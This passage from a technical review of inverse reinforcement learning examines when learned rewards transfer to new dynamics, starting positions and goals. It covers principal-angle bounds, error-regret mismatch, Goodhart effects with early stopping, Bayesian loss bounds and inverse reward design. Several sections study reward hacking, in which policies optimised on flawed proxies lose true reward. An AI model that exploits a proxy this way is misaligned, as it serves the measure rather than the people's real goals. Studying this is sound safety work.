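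- In the second, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, plus a small amount β if the expert takes action 0 in state 0.

Suppose an IRL method returns the negative of the true reward, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The first expert is optimal under it, because an agent whose actions have no effect would choose at random under any reward that depends only on the state. The second is nearly optimal. With β = 0.01, action 0 makes the rewarding state slightly harder to reach, so the expert takes it 49.8% of the time when in state 0, compared with 50.2% for an expert with the opposite reward. The gap between these figures would reach two standard errors only after about 50,000 recorded choices.

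The recovered reward is then used to train an agent in a third environment. The agent cannot leave state 1 once it arrives, and in state 0 it can stay with action 0 or move to state 1 with action 1. An agent trained on the true reward leaves state 0 with a probability of 79% at each step, compared with 4% for one trained on the recovered reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put the loss at about 4.81. The scale is the total discounted reward plus the bonus for varied actions, on which the best possible score is about 16.2 and the agent with the recovered reward gets about 11.4. Half of the runs start in state 1, where nothing can go wrong. The whole loss comes from the other half, which score 5.9 on average instead of 15.5. (The paper's formula for the third environment has state 1 where these figures require state 0. As printed, it would give a loss of about 1.14.)

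The example is contrived, but real tasks often have aspects on which the demonstrator's actions have almost no effect. Someone who demonstrates window cleaning only on sturdy closed windows never makes a choice that affects whether a window opens, so the recordings are equally compatible with wanting it open or shut.

### Restricting the reward to states

One remedy is to allow only rewards that depend on the current state alone. Such a reward does not depend on the outcome of an action, so S′-redistribution cannot alter it. Shaping can turn one state-only reward into another only if the expected potential of the next state is the same for every action, because otherwise the difference between the rewards would depend on the action. When the demonstrator's actions have sufficiently varied effects, only a constant potential meets this requirement. The demonstrations then determine the reward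 up to a constant, which is enough for transfer to any dynamics.

The two-state example fails this condition. The true reward and its negative both depend only on the state, but every potential meets the requirement because the first expert's actions have no effect.

The restriction also has a drawback when people care about how the robot acts as well as where it ends up. A state-only reward cannot penalise sudden acceleration unless the engineer includes acceleration in the state. Adversarial IRL imitated a running robot much less well under this restriction. An engineer who imposes the restriction assumes something about the task that the demonstrations can't confirm.

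### Demonstrations from different environments

Demonstrations of the same task in a second environment also narrow down the reward, because a change to the reward that doesn't affect the expert's behaviour in one environment may affect it in the other. Earlier work had turned this into an exact test, the *rank condition*, for two experts who pursue the same reward.

In the two-state example, a reward over states and actions consists of four numbers, so it is a point in a four-dimensional space. The shaping changes that leave the expert's behaviour unchanged in the first environment form a plane in this space, with one direction for each state's potential. The shaping changes that leave it unchanged in the second environment form another plane. Both planes contain the line of constant changes, which add the same amount to all four numbers. If the planes share only that line, the two experts'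 behaviour together determines the reward up to a constant.

In general, let E be the matrix that copies each state's potential to all the actions available there, and let P⁰ and P¹ be the matrices that compute the expected potential of the next state in the two environments. The columns of E − γP⁰ and E − γP¹ span the two sets of invisible changes. The matrix formed by placing these two side by side must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Each contributes |S| dimensions, and one is subtracted because both sets contain the constants.

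The two-state example meets this condition for every β above zero, yet the recovered reward was still the exact opposite of the true one. With β = 0.01 the planes are distinct but almost parallel, so a reward can lie far from the truth and remain close to both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two planes to more dimensions. The first principal angle is always zero because of the shared constants, so the second one matters. If θ is that angle, they prove that the loss in any new environment is at most

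ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where ε̂ is how far the experts appear to fall short of optimal under the recovered reward, and η and σ are constants of the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

They tested the prediction on a windy grid. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the wind pushed each expert an extra step with a probability between 1% and 100%. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the recovered rewards then transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless one where the effects of the actions were swapped. Each expert gave between 1,000 and a million demonstrations, far more than Finn and colleagues collected on their robot.

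The bound is too loose to use as a safety margin. With the numbers from the two-state example and rewards between −1 and 1, the published formula multiplies ε̂ by more than 10¹⁵, even when the planes are at right angles. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. They show which property of the environments matters, but not how many demonstrations a robot needs.

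### Small changes of dynamics

A single expert is enough if the new dynamics are close to the old ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss in this case by the larger of two terms, one that grows with ε̂ and one that grows with the square of the sine of the largest principal angle between the two environments. That angle is small when the transition probabilities are similar. A large angle between the training environment and the one where the robot will work is therefore harmful, even though a large angle between two training environments is helpful.

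This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's result that even a tiny change in dynamics removes all guarantees. The results differ because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the reward, which rules out changes like adding 180 for slipping, and measure the loss in units of reward. Skalse and Abate's distance instead ignores scale, so a very weak preference in the wrong direction counts as a complete reversal.

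The bounded version is more realistic for a robot that moves to a slightly more slippery pane of glass. It supports the common intuition that a learned reward will still work after small changes, although its constants are again large and the changes it covers may be very small.

### Choosing what to demonstrate

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study how to choose environments when different ones reveal different things about a reward. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each piece of feedback means that one path is at least as good as another, so it constrains the weights only through the difference between the two paths' feature totals. The researchers prove that if a second environment contains a feature difference that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce, then even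 unlimited feedback from the first leaves the reward ambiguous.

They also compare demonstrations with other kinds of feedback. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because each one shows that a path is better than all the alternatives from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, it is more informative to have a person say which of two paths is better, because optimal demonstrations never show which of two suboptimal paths is better. That can matter when furniture in a new room blocks the best path and the robot has to choose between the second-best and the third-best.

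Their teaching algorithm, HSCOT, first picks the environments that add the most new constraints, then picks the most useful feedback within them. They tested it on two sets of 50 small grid worlds, one set with lava and one without, and held out ten worlds in each set from teaching. The rewards that HSCOT taught led to no loss in the held-out worlds without lava and almost none in those with lava. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left a clear loss in both.

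With demonstrations in the ordinary grids, the random teacher used slightly more environments than HSCOT, averaging 5.2 compared with 4.3. So collecting demonstrations in many rooms doesn't help much if the choices people face there are all alike.

HSCOT has advantages that no robotics team would have. The teacher knows the true reward and the dynamics of every training environment, the worlds are small and predictable, and an engineer has supplied the right features. The held-out worlds also come from the same generator as the training worlds. Larian and colleagues leave continuous movements and noisy human feedback for future work. A person can still apply the principle roughly, for example by demonstrating window cleaning on a few windows chosen to force different trade-offs instead of twenty similar ones.

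### Wrong assumptions about people

Everything so far assumes that the method models the demonstrator correctly, which it rarely does. The three standard models discount future rewards by a fixed factor per step, while behavioural research suggests that people discount steeply at first and more gently later. People also tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, which none of the three models includes.

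Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the model of the demonstrator's behaviour are harmless. If the model assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, no error is harmless. If the aim is only to recover the best policies, the Boltzmann model works for any demonstrator who takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. If the aim is to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann and entropy models can be wrong only about how random the demonstrator is.

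Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics are much more serious. However small the error, no method based on the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward lies within 0.5 of the true one on the scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards 0.5 apart are nearly unrelated. Such errors can easily occur because demonstrators act on their beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. Someone who wrongly thinks a pane of glass is fragile will press lightly, and a method that assumes the glass's true strength will infer that the person prefers light pressure.

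Small errors in the estimated policy can also reverse the inferred reward. The proof uses rewards so close to zero that opposite preferences produce almost the same behaviour. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't exclude these cases, because adding a large shaping term can bring a near-zero reward up to that size.

These are again worst cases, and the experimental evidence is milder. Skalse and Abate cite *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), which found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Improving models of human behaviour is therefore worthwhile, even if no model will be exact.

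One could also learn the behavioural model from data, but a person's behaviour reflects both their goals and their mistakes, and the same action can come from either. A demonstrator who wipes a pane twice may want it very clean, or may have forgotten that they had already wiped it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann considered learning the reward and the behavioural model together from the same observations. Skalse and Abate describe the paper as proving that a preference for simple explanations always admits degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour but get the goals wrong.

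*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids that problem by using additional information. It uses ordinary supervised learning to train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them, so that the network can predict the reward behind new behaviour. Nobody has to specify in advance whether people are optimal, forgetful or impatient. If people in the training examples often wipe a window pane twice by mistake, the network can learn to discount the second wipe.

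Whoever collects such examples, however, has to know the true reward in each one, for instance by telling people which task to perform. The network also learns only how those people behave in those tasks, so it may infer the wrong reward from a demonstrator with different habits. If two rewards lead people to behave in exactly the same way, the network can only favour the one that was more common in its training examples. That may be a good guess for familiar household tasks but a poor one for a task missing from the examples.

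## Theory: how an error in the reward becomes a failure of the policy

Even when demonstrations determine the reward, a trained network will only approximate it. Engineers usually judge the network by its average error on recordings held back from training. This average can be tiny even when the policy trained on the network fails completely. The average weights each action by how often it occurs in the data, but the policy chooses actions that the network scores highly.

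### A small average error

Suppose a robot at a window can either wipe the pane, for a true reward of 1, or pull the handle, for a true reward of 0. Of 1,000 recorded actions, 999 are wipes and one is a pull. The reward model correctly assigns 1 to wiping but assigns 10 to pulling. Its average error over the recorded actions is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, or 1% of the gap between the best and worst true rewards, so the model looks very accurate.

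A policy optimised for this model pulls the handle every time, because 10 is more than 1, and earns no true reward. The model's average error on the actions this policy takes is 10, a thousand times its error on the data.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch* and work out when it can occur. They divide the average error by the range of the true reward and measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is *safe* for an error ε and a regret L if every reward model with average error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

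Their positive result is that a low enough error guarantees low regret, provided that every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the data. In an online summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × D_min × L

Here J is a policy's true return, R is the true reward, and D_min is the probability of the rarest state–action pair in the data. For the window robot with L = 1, this requires an error below 0.0007. The exact threshold is 0.001, which is the average error when the handle is overvalued just enough to tie with wiping.

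D_min makes the guarantee almost useless for robots. The very coarse grid for a seven-jointed arm in an earlier section had 10¹⁴ states, so even data spread uniformly over them would give the rarest state a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁴. The average error would have to be smaller still. Real demonstrations also fail the first condition, since people cleaning a window leave out most of the actions they could take.

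The negative result assumes a fixed limit ε on the reward model's error. The data are unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and everything that policy does makes up less than a share ε of the data. A reward model can then overvalue everything that policy does without exceeding the limit. In the example, pulling makes up 0.1% of the data, which is below the permitted error of 1%.

Sometimes no data distribution is safe. If a robot has 100 ways to fail badly that share no state–action pair, at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less, however the data is collected. A robot in a cluttered kitchen could plausibly have that many, although each would have to start with a different action.

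These results concern the worst reward model that meets the error limit, not the one that training would probably produce. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many real failures the results explain. The IRL loops described earlier also give some protection, because they add the policy's own attempts to the data. However, the theorems assume a small error relative to the true reward, which is a favourable assumption for IRL because demonstrations never show the true reward directly.

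### Staying close to a reference policy

A common precaution is to penalise the policy for departing from a *reference policy*, such as one cloned from the demonstrations. The algorithm then maximises the learned return minus λ times a measure of the departure. Fluri and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't remove the problem.

If the data cover every state–action pair, a low enough error again guarantees that the new policy has less regret than the reference, as long as there was room for improvement under the penalty. But for any fixed error and any λ, the data are unsafe if they give too little probability to the actions of a worst possible policy. The threshold depends on λ, the environment and the type of penalty.

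The window robot shows why. A standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities are from the reference ones. For a single decision, the best policy under this penalty takes each action with a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(learned reward / λ).

If the reference policy copies the data, it pulls the handle 0.1% of the time. With λ = 1, the learned rewards of 10 and 1 multiply the odds of pulling by e⁹, or about 8,100, so the robot pulls the handle 89% of the time. Raising λ to 2 reduces this to 8%, but a larger reward error can cancel the reduction. If the model overvalues pulling by 20 instead of 10, the robot pulls the handle 93% of the time even with λ = 2, although the average error is still only 0.02.

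This problem is worse for rarer actions. The overvaluation needed to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of an action's rarity, while the action's weight in the average error shrinks in proportion to its probability. A larger λ would help, but it would also hold the policy back when the reward model is right, which leaves less reason to run reinforcement learning.

### Why the true reward rises before it falls

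Training a policy on a flawed reward, or *proxy*, often raises the true reward at first, but may lower it as training continues. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern with geometry.

They describe each policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. A policy's return is the sum of the entries in its list, each multiplied by its reward. A reward therefore defines a direction in this space, and training moves the policy as far as possible that way. If the angle between two rewards is zero, they rank all policies in the same order. (The angle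 ignores any part of a reward that no policy can influence.)

Suppose the window robot can wipe the pane, wipe the frame or wait. The true rewards are 1, 0.2 and 0, and the learned rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0. The possible policies form a triangle with one corner for each action, and the directions of the two rewards in the plane of the triangle are 60 degrees apart. An untrained robot that spends a third of its time on each action earns an average true reward of 0.40 per step.

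At first, training mainly replaces waiting with wiping, which both rewards favour. By the time the robot has stopped waiting, it spends 44% of its time on the pane and 56% on the frame, and earns a true reward of 0.56. The policy is now on an edge of the triangle, where it can gain more learned reward only by giving up time on the pane for time on the frame. As it moves along that edge, the learned reward rises from 0.91 to 1, while the true reward falls to 0.20, half of what the untrained robot earned.

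When a robot has many states, its policy meets many such edges and faces during training. At each one the policy has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The turns also take the policy further from the direction of the learned reward, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training goes on.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in 30,400 cases, using small grids, randomly generated environments and tree-shaped ones, and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. Their proxies were mixtures of the true reward and a random one, and ranged from nearly right to unrelated to the true reward. The figure therefore shows that the effect is common, but it isn't an estimate of how often it happens with rewards learned from demonstrations.

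Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that strong optimisation becomes harmful when extreme errors in the proxy are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the true goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a formal model, that a capable enough optimiser causes catastrophe unless the designer supplies an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The same kind of optimiser can still improve on the status quo if its capabilities are suitably limited.

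### Stopping early

The geometry also suggests when to stop training. If the learned reward is known to be at most an angle θ from the true one, training should end once the gain in learned reward, per unit of change in the occupancy measure, falls below sin θ times the steepest gain possible where no edge restricts the direction of change. Training past that point would lower the return under at least one reward within the angle θ of the learned one. If the gains shrink steadily during training, stopping there also maximises the worst-case return over those rewards.

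For the window robot, the gain is 0.75 per unit inside the triangle and 0.14 along the edge. With θ = 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.65, so training stops at the edge, where the true reward is 0.56. An engineer who wrongly believed the angle to be under 10 degrees would use a threshold of 0.13, and training would continue until the true reward fell to 0.20. But if the learned reward had been exactly right, stopping at the edge would have left the true reward at 0.91 instead of 1.

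In the tests by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every drop. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, which is when an engineer most needs the rule.

Finding the angle θ is the hard part. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the learning method and the amount of data, or by having experts judge the true reward directly. But θ also depends on the dynamics, because they determine which policies are possible. A bound that holds in the room where someone gave the demonstrations may therefore not hold in another room.

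### Bounding the loss before deployment

Early stopping represents all uncertainty about the reward with a single angle. *Bayesian IRL* assigns a probability to every candidate reward. It starts with a prior and multiplies each reward's probability by the probability that a person with that reward would take the recorded actions. The result is called the *posterior*. Most versions assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, with a parameter β for how reliably the person picks the best action.

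Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses the posterior to bound how much true reward a policy will lose, before anyone runs it on a robot:

1. Draw a large number of rewards from the posterior.
2. For each one, compute the best possible return and subtract the return of the policy under test.
3. Sort these losses and take one near the top as the bound.

The binomial distribution determines which of the ranked losses to take. With 100 independent draws, for example, the 99th smallest loss has a 96% probability of lying above the 95th percentile of the posterior. Brown's sampler produces dependent draws, so in practice it needs more of them.

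Brown tested the method on 200 random grid worlds. After a single demonstration, the bound exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average, and it was a valid upper bound 98% of the time. An older bound gave 142.59 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to get down to 0.94. No policy in these worlds could lose more than 10, so 0.94 is useful after one demonstration, but improving on 142.59 is less impressive than it sounds because a bound that high is uninformative.

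A driving simulation shows what the posterior adds. Brown gave the algorithm one demonstration of safe driving, in which the car changed lanes at random, and had it rank three policies. One drove safely but preferred the right lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. The Bayesian bound ranked them in that order, with losses of at most 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44. A simpler bound, based on the worst possible reward however unlikely, ranked the safe driver last because its lane preference differed from the demonstration more than the other drivers' collisions did.

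The bound is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the posterior. When the simulated demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, setting β to 50 treated its mistakes as deliberate, and the bound often fell below the true loss. Values from just above 1 up to 10 worked well, but an engineer wouldn't know the right range in advance. Brown also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If no feature records whether the window is open, none of the sampled rewards can penalise an open window, and the bound won't account for that danger.

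The method also takes a lot of computation, because it solves a full decision problem for every reward it samples. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) avoid this by estimating a distribution over the long-term value of each action, then deriving the reward from it in a single step. Their approach is the first Bayesian IRL method shown to train from raw pixels, on two Atari games. They caution that its uncertainty estimates are trained only where there is data, and recommend adding other recordings, such as the learner's own attempts, to cover states the expert never visits.

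An engineer can also use the posterior to choose the policy. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) maximises a mixture of the expected return over all sampled rewards and the *conditional value at risk*, the average return over only the worst few per cent of cases. The user sets the balance, and more protection against the worst cases means a lower expected return. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to continuous movements.

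### Planning against the worst reward

When there is no sensible prior, a planner can choose the policy that minimises the largest possible regret over all rewards that fit the data.

In the carpet example, the recordings determined only that the carpet penalty was 1.386 more than the penalty per metre. Someone then moved the furniture so that the detour became 5 metres longer than the direct path. Suppose the penalty per metre is between 0.1 and 1. At 0.1 the detour is better by 0.99, and at 1 the carpet is better by 2.61. A cautious robot that has to pick one route therefore drives over the carpet, because it risks losing at most 0.99 that way, compared with 2.61 on the detour. If the engineer had capped the penalty per metre at 0.5, the detour would have risked only 0.61, so the robot would have taken it.

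The demonstrations don't determine that cap, but Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that without one, the worst-case loss is infinite for every policy. They add that it is unclear what bias a particular cap introduces, and that the resulting policy can be too conservative and is computationally hard to find in general. They prefer to average over the rewards that fit the demonstrations, which also needs a cap but gives extreme rewards less influence.

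In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue for worst-case reasoning. They say most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and don't estimate how wrong it could be. Their framework measures how much information is missing for a given purpose by the smallest achievable worst-case loss. If that loss is too high, the engineer must collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

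The framework covers planning under new dynamics, but their algorithm, Rob-ReL, only estimates how much a person prefers one policy to another. In their example, the algorithm receives six pieces of feedback from a simulated person, Alice, who likes some objects on a road more than others. Under the rewards that fit this feedback, the difference between the two policies ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.20, while the true value was 0.39. The midpoint can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Halving the worst error is worthwhile, but the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred.

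Newer work applies worst-case training to reinforcement learning more broadly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports better worst-case performance than earlier defences against reward hacking in several environments. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that worst-case training works better after removing rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Otherwise, the search for a damaging reward can get stuck on changes that don't affect behaviour.

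### Treating the reward as evidence

The earlier thought experiment about a robot and lava comes from *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They propose that a robot should take the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, and as evidence only about the environments the designer had in mind. Their model assumes that a designer with true weights w* writes down weights w̃ with a probability proportional to

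exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment).

If the training environment has no lava, the weight on lava does not affect behaviour there. The designer's choice therefore gives no information about that weight, and a large penalty remains as plausible as before. The robot samples several rewards from the resulting posterior and plans for the worst of them, which leads it around the lava.

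The idea also applies to learned rewards. One of the paper's approximations runs maximum-entropy IRL on the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, treating that behaviour as demonstrations. A cautious planner given only recordings of closed windows would likewise keep the window shut.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grids in which lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training map. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers for each cell. The designer's reward came from 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target cells. Robots that planned cautiously entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as one of the three familiar terrains. The literal robots were likely to meet at least one lava cell that the classifier had labelled as the target.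 The cautious robots faced a harder inference problem, because a weighted sum of the 50 numbers can't exactly reproduce a classifier's labels. They had to find weights that matched the behaviour from training and estimate how uncertain those weights were.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because only differences in reward affect behaviour. Suppose reward A gives two routes 6 and 4, while reward B gives them 1 and 2. The worst cases are 1 and 2, so the planner takes the second route. Adding 10 to both of B's values doesn't change which route is better under B, but the worst cases are now 6 and 4, so the planner takes the first. Regret avoids this by comparing each route with the best one under the same reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead subtracted a baseline from each reward, and got the best results when the baseline was the reward for typical behaviour in training.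 They suspect this worked because the test maps resembled the training map, but a new building may not resemble the one where a robot was trained.

The method assumes that the designer was roughly competent, that a weighted sum of the features can express the true reward, and that the robot can solve the planning problem many times. It reduces performance because the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including things that would be good. For example, a window-cleaning robot might not touch a new type of glass.

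Some methods let the user choose how much reward to give up for caution. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learns from demonstrations what a robot must not do, at a confidence level that the user sets. On a simulated walking robot, raising the level from 30% to 90% reduced violations, but the robot also collected less reward.

A robot may do better to ask a person for help than to avoid everything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. Brown gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed and asks for more demonstrations until the bound on its loss is acceptably low. Both proposals depend on the robot being uncertain where its learned reward might be wrong, and a missing feature can keep its uncertainty low where the danger is greatest.

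## Simulated tests with new starting positions, goals and dynamics

The theorems describe what can go wrong with a learned reward, but not how often it does, which simulators can help to estimate. Researchers write a true reward, train a program on it to act as the demonstrator, and hide that reward from the IRL algorithm, which learns its own reward from the demonstrations. The researchers then freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it in a changed setting, and score the policy with the true reward. The drawback is that, unlike people, these demonstrators don't forget things or misjudge the strength of the glass.

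### A moved wall and a damaged ant

Fu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on adversarial IRL, which they had designed to separate the reward from the dynamics. A point had to move through a small maze to a goal. In the demonstrations, a wall forced it to go round on the left. They then moved the wall so the point had to go round on the right, and trained a new policy without changing the learned reward.

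When the learned reward depended only on the state, the new policy averaged −8.82 over five runs, close to the −8.45 of a policy trained on the true reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, the score fell to −31.2, because the reward encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked. Both rewards came from the same algorithm, and the researchers trained a new policy on each, so the restriction to states explains the difference. This agrees with the theory that a reward that scores actions can come to depend on the dynamics of the training room.

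The second test changed the robot itself. The demonstrations showed a simulated four-legged "ant" running, and for the test the researchers disabled and shrank its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face the direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, although it had run sideways in the demonstrations. This new gait was sensible, but its score of 130.3 was well under half of the 315.5 reached with the true reward. The ant did not move forward with the reward that depended on actions, which scored −41.4, or with a policy copied over without retraining, which scored −58.8.

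Both tasks suit a state-only reward because success depends on where the body goes. Fu and colleagues report only averages, so it is unclear how much the five runs differed. They also changed only the dynamics, but a working robot has to start from new places and reach new goals too.

### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

Szot and colleagues designed BC-IRL to learn rewards that work for new starting positions and goals. They argue that maximum-entropy methods tend to learn rewards that are high only near the demonstrated states, which give little guidance to a robot that starts elsewhere. BC-IRL therefore evaluates a reward by the actions of a policy trained on it.

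Let ψ be the parameters of the reward network and θ those of the policy. In the simplest version, the robot makes some attempts and updates its policy to

θ′ = θ + α × average of [(discounted sum of R_ψ over the states that follow) × ∇ log π_θ(a|s)],

where α is the step size. This update makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it. The algorithm then compares the updated policy with the demonstrations:

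L(ψ) = average of (π_θ′(s) − a)² over the demonstrated states s and actions a.

The reward doesn't appear directly in L, but it influenced the update from θ to θ′. By the chain rule,

dL/dψ = average of 2(π_θ′(s) − a) × dπ_θ′(s)/dθ′ × dθ′/dψ.

The last factor measures how a slightly different reward would have changed the policy update. The algorithm changes ψ in the direction that reduces L, and the robot makes new attempts.

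Suppose a demonstrator presses a cloth against a window with a force of 3 newtons. The robot currently presses with 1 newton on average, and the reward model is −(force − ψ)², which is highest when the force equals ψ. If ψ starts at 0 and the step size α is 0.1, one policy update changes the force to 1 + 0.1 × 2 × (0 − 1) = 0.8, and the squared error is (0.8 − 3)² = 4.84. If ψ had been 1, the force would have stayed at 1 and the error would have been 4, so the algorithm raises ψ. With suitable step sizes, the robot's force and ψ both settle at 3.

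The version that Szot and colleagues tested replaces the simple update with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and uses a reward that depends only on the state. It updates the policy once per reward update, continuing from the previous policy each time. It is sensitive to its settings. On a robot arm task, raising the policy's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the success rate from 66–100% to 11–59%, depending on the reward's learning rate.

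Szot and colleagues attribute BC-IRL's better generalisation to the robot's exploration, which exposes the reward to states outside the demonstrations. But guided cost learning and adversarial IRL also learn from the robot's attempts. Those two methods use the attempts to lower the reward for undemonstrated behaviour, whereas BC-IRL uses them to calculate which changes to the reward would make the policy act more like the demonstrator.

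### Four demonstrations of reaching a point

The first test used a task small enough to plot, in which a point on a plane had five steps to reach a goal at the centre. The four demonstrations started from the four corners. The researchers then froze the learned rewards and trained new policies on them, once from the old starting areas and once from new ones that didn't overlap. Each policy trained for 5 million steps.

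The table gives the final distance to the goal, while the paper's formula squares this distance. The exact version of maximum-entropy IRL divides the plane into cells so it can compute the sum over all paths instead of estimating it.

| Method | Policy trained along with the reward | New policy, old starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
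| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | none | 0.30 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

BC-IRL learned a reward shaped like a bowl, which improved steadily towards the centre from every side. Adversarial IRL learned one shaped like an X, with high values along the four demonstrated paths and low values between them.

Each average in the table comes from only three runs and can hide large differences between them. The paper calls the ± figures standard errors, but three non-negative numbers that average 0.53 can't have a standard error above 0.53. If the figures are standard deviations between runs, as in another of the paper's tables, then one run of adversarial IRL scored about 1.4 and the other two scored below 0.2. On the same reading, one run of exact maximum-entropy IRL scored about 1.1 and the other two ended almost exactly on the goal, closer than BC-IRL. BC-IRL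 would then be more reliable but not always more accurate.

Slow learning also caused part of the failure. When Szot and colleagues gave adversarial IRL 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the policy finished 0.08 from the goal on the new starts, the same as on the old ones. All four arms of the X meet at the goal, so a policy that wanders for long enough will find the high reward there. The learned reward peaked only 0.04 from the true goal, compared with 0.02 for BC-IRL. More practice can make up for a reward that gives little guidance on the way to the goal, but not for one that peaks in the wrong place.

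The two research teams disagree about how much guidance a reward should contain. Adversarial IRL discards its shaping term after training, although in theory that term contains the guidance a new learner needs. Fu and colleagues say their reward transferred well to the changed maze because it lacked shaping. A bowl-shaped reward helps a robot that starts in a new place on an open plane, but in a maze it could draw the robot towards a wall that blocks its way to the goal.

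BC-IRL did worse on a harder version of the task, with an obstacle in the way and 100 demonstrations. The policy trained along with the reward scored 0.08 (lower is better), but new policies scored 0.62 from the old starts and 0.79 ± 0.65 from new ones. Exact maximum-entropy IRL scored 0.83 ± 0.01 from the new starts, so BC-IRL's lead is too small to mean much given the spread in its scores. The new policies had only a third as much training as the original one, which may explain some of the drop in performance. Policies trained with a hand-written reward for each reduction in distance to the goal did better than those trained with the BC-IRL reward.

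### New targets for a robot arm

The next test used a simulated arm with seven joints, which had 20 steps to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with sides of 20 centimetres. The test targets were inside larger cubes with sides of 25, 40 and 55 centimetres, the largest having about 21 times the volume of the original. In each test setting, the researchers either trained a new policy on the learned reward or used the old policy without further training. The table shows how often the arm reached its target.

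| What the researchers transferred | 25 cm | 40 cm | 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from BC-IRL | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Policy from BC-IRL | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| Reward from adversarial IRL | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| Policy from adversarial IRL | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| Policy from behavioural cloning | 86% | 56% | 35% |

In the 40-centimetre cube, transferring the reward worked much better than transferring the policy for both IRL methods. This is good evidence for the traditional argument that rewards transfer better than policies. In the largest cube, though, the reward from adversarial IRL did no better than that method's policy or simple cloning. (An appendix to the paper gives 38% instead of 34% for this reward, which doesn't change the conclusion.) A learned reward can therefore lose its advantage over a policy when the new setting differs enough from the old one.

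BC-IRL's 76% is well above the 34%, and the gap is probably real even though these are averages of three runs and BC-IRL's spread was 16 percentage points. But the comparison between rewards and policies is uneven. Every policy trained on a transferred reward had a million steps of practice in the new setting (at least 50,000 attempts of 20 steps each), while the transferred policies had none. This is arguably fair, since only a reward makes unsupervised practice possible, but that much practice is easy to run in a simulator and would be very hard to run on a physical arm.

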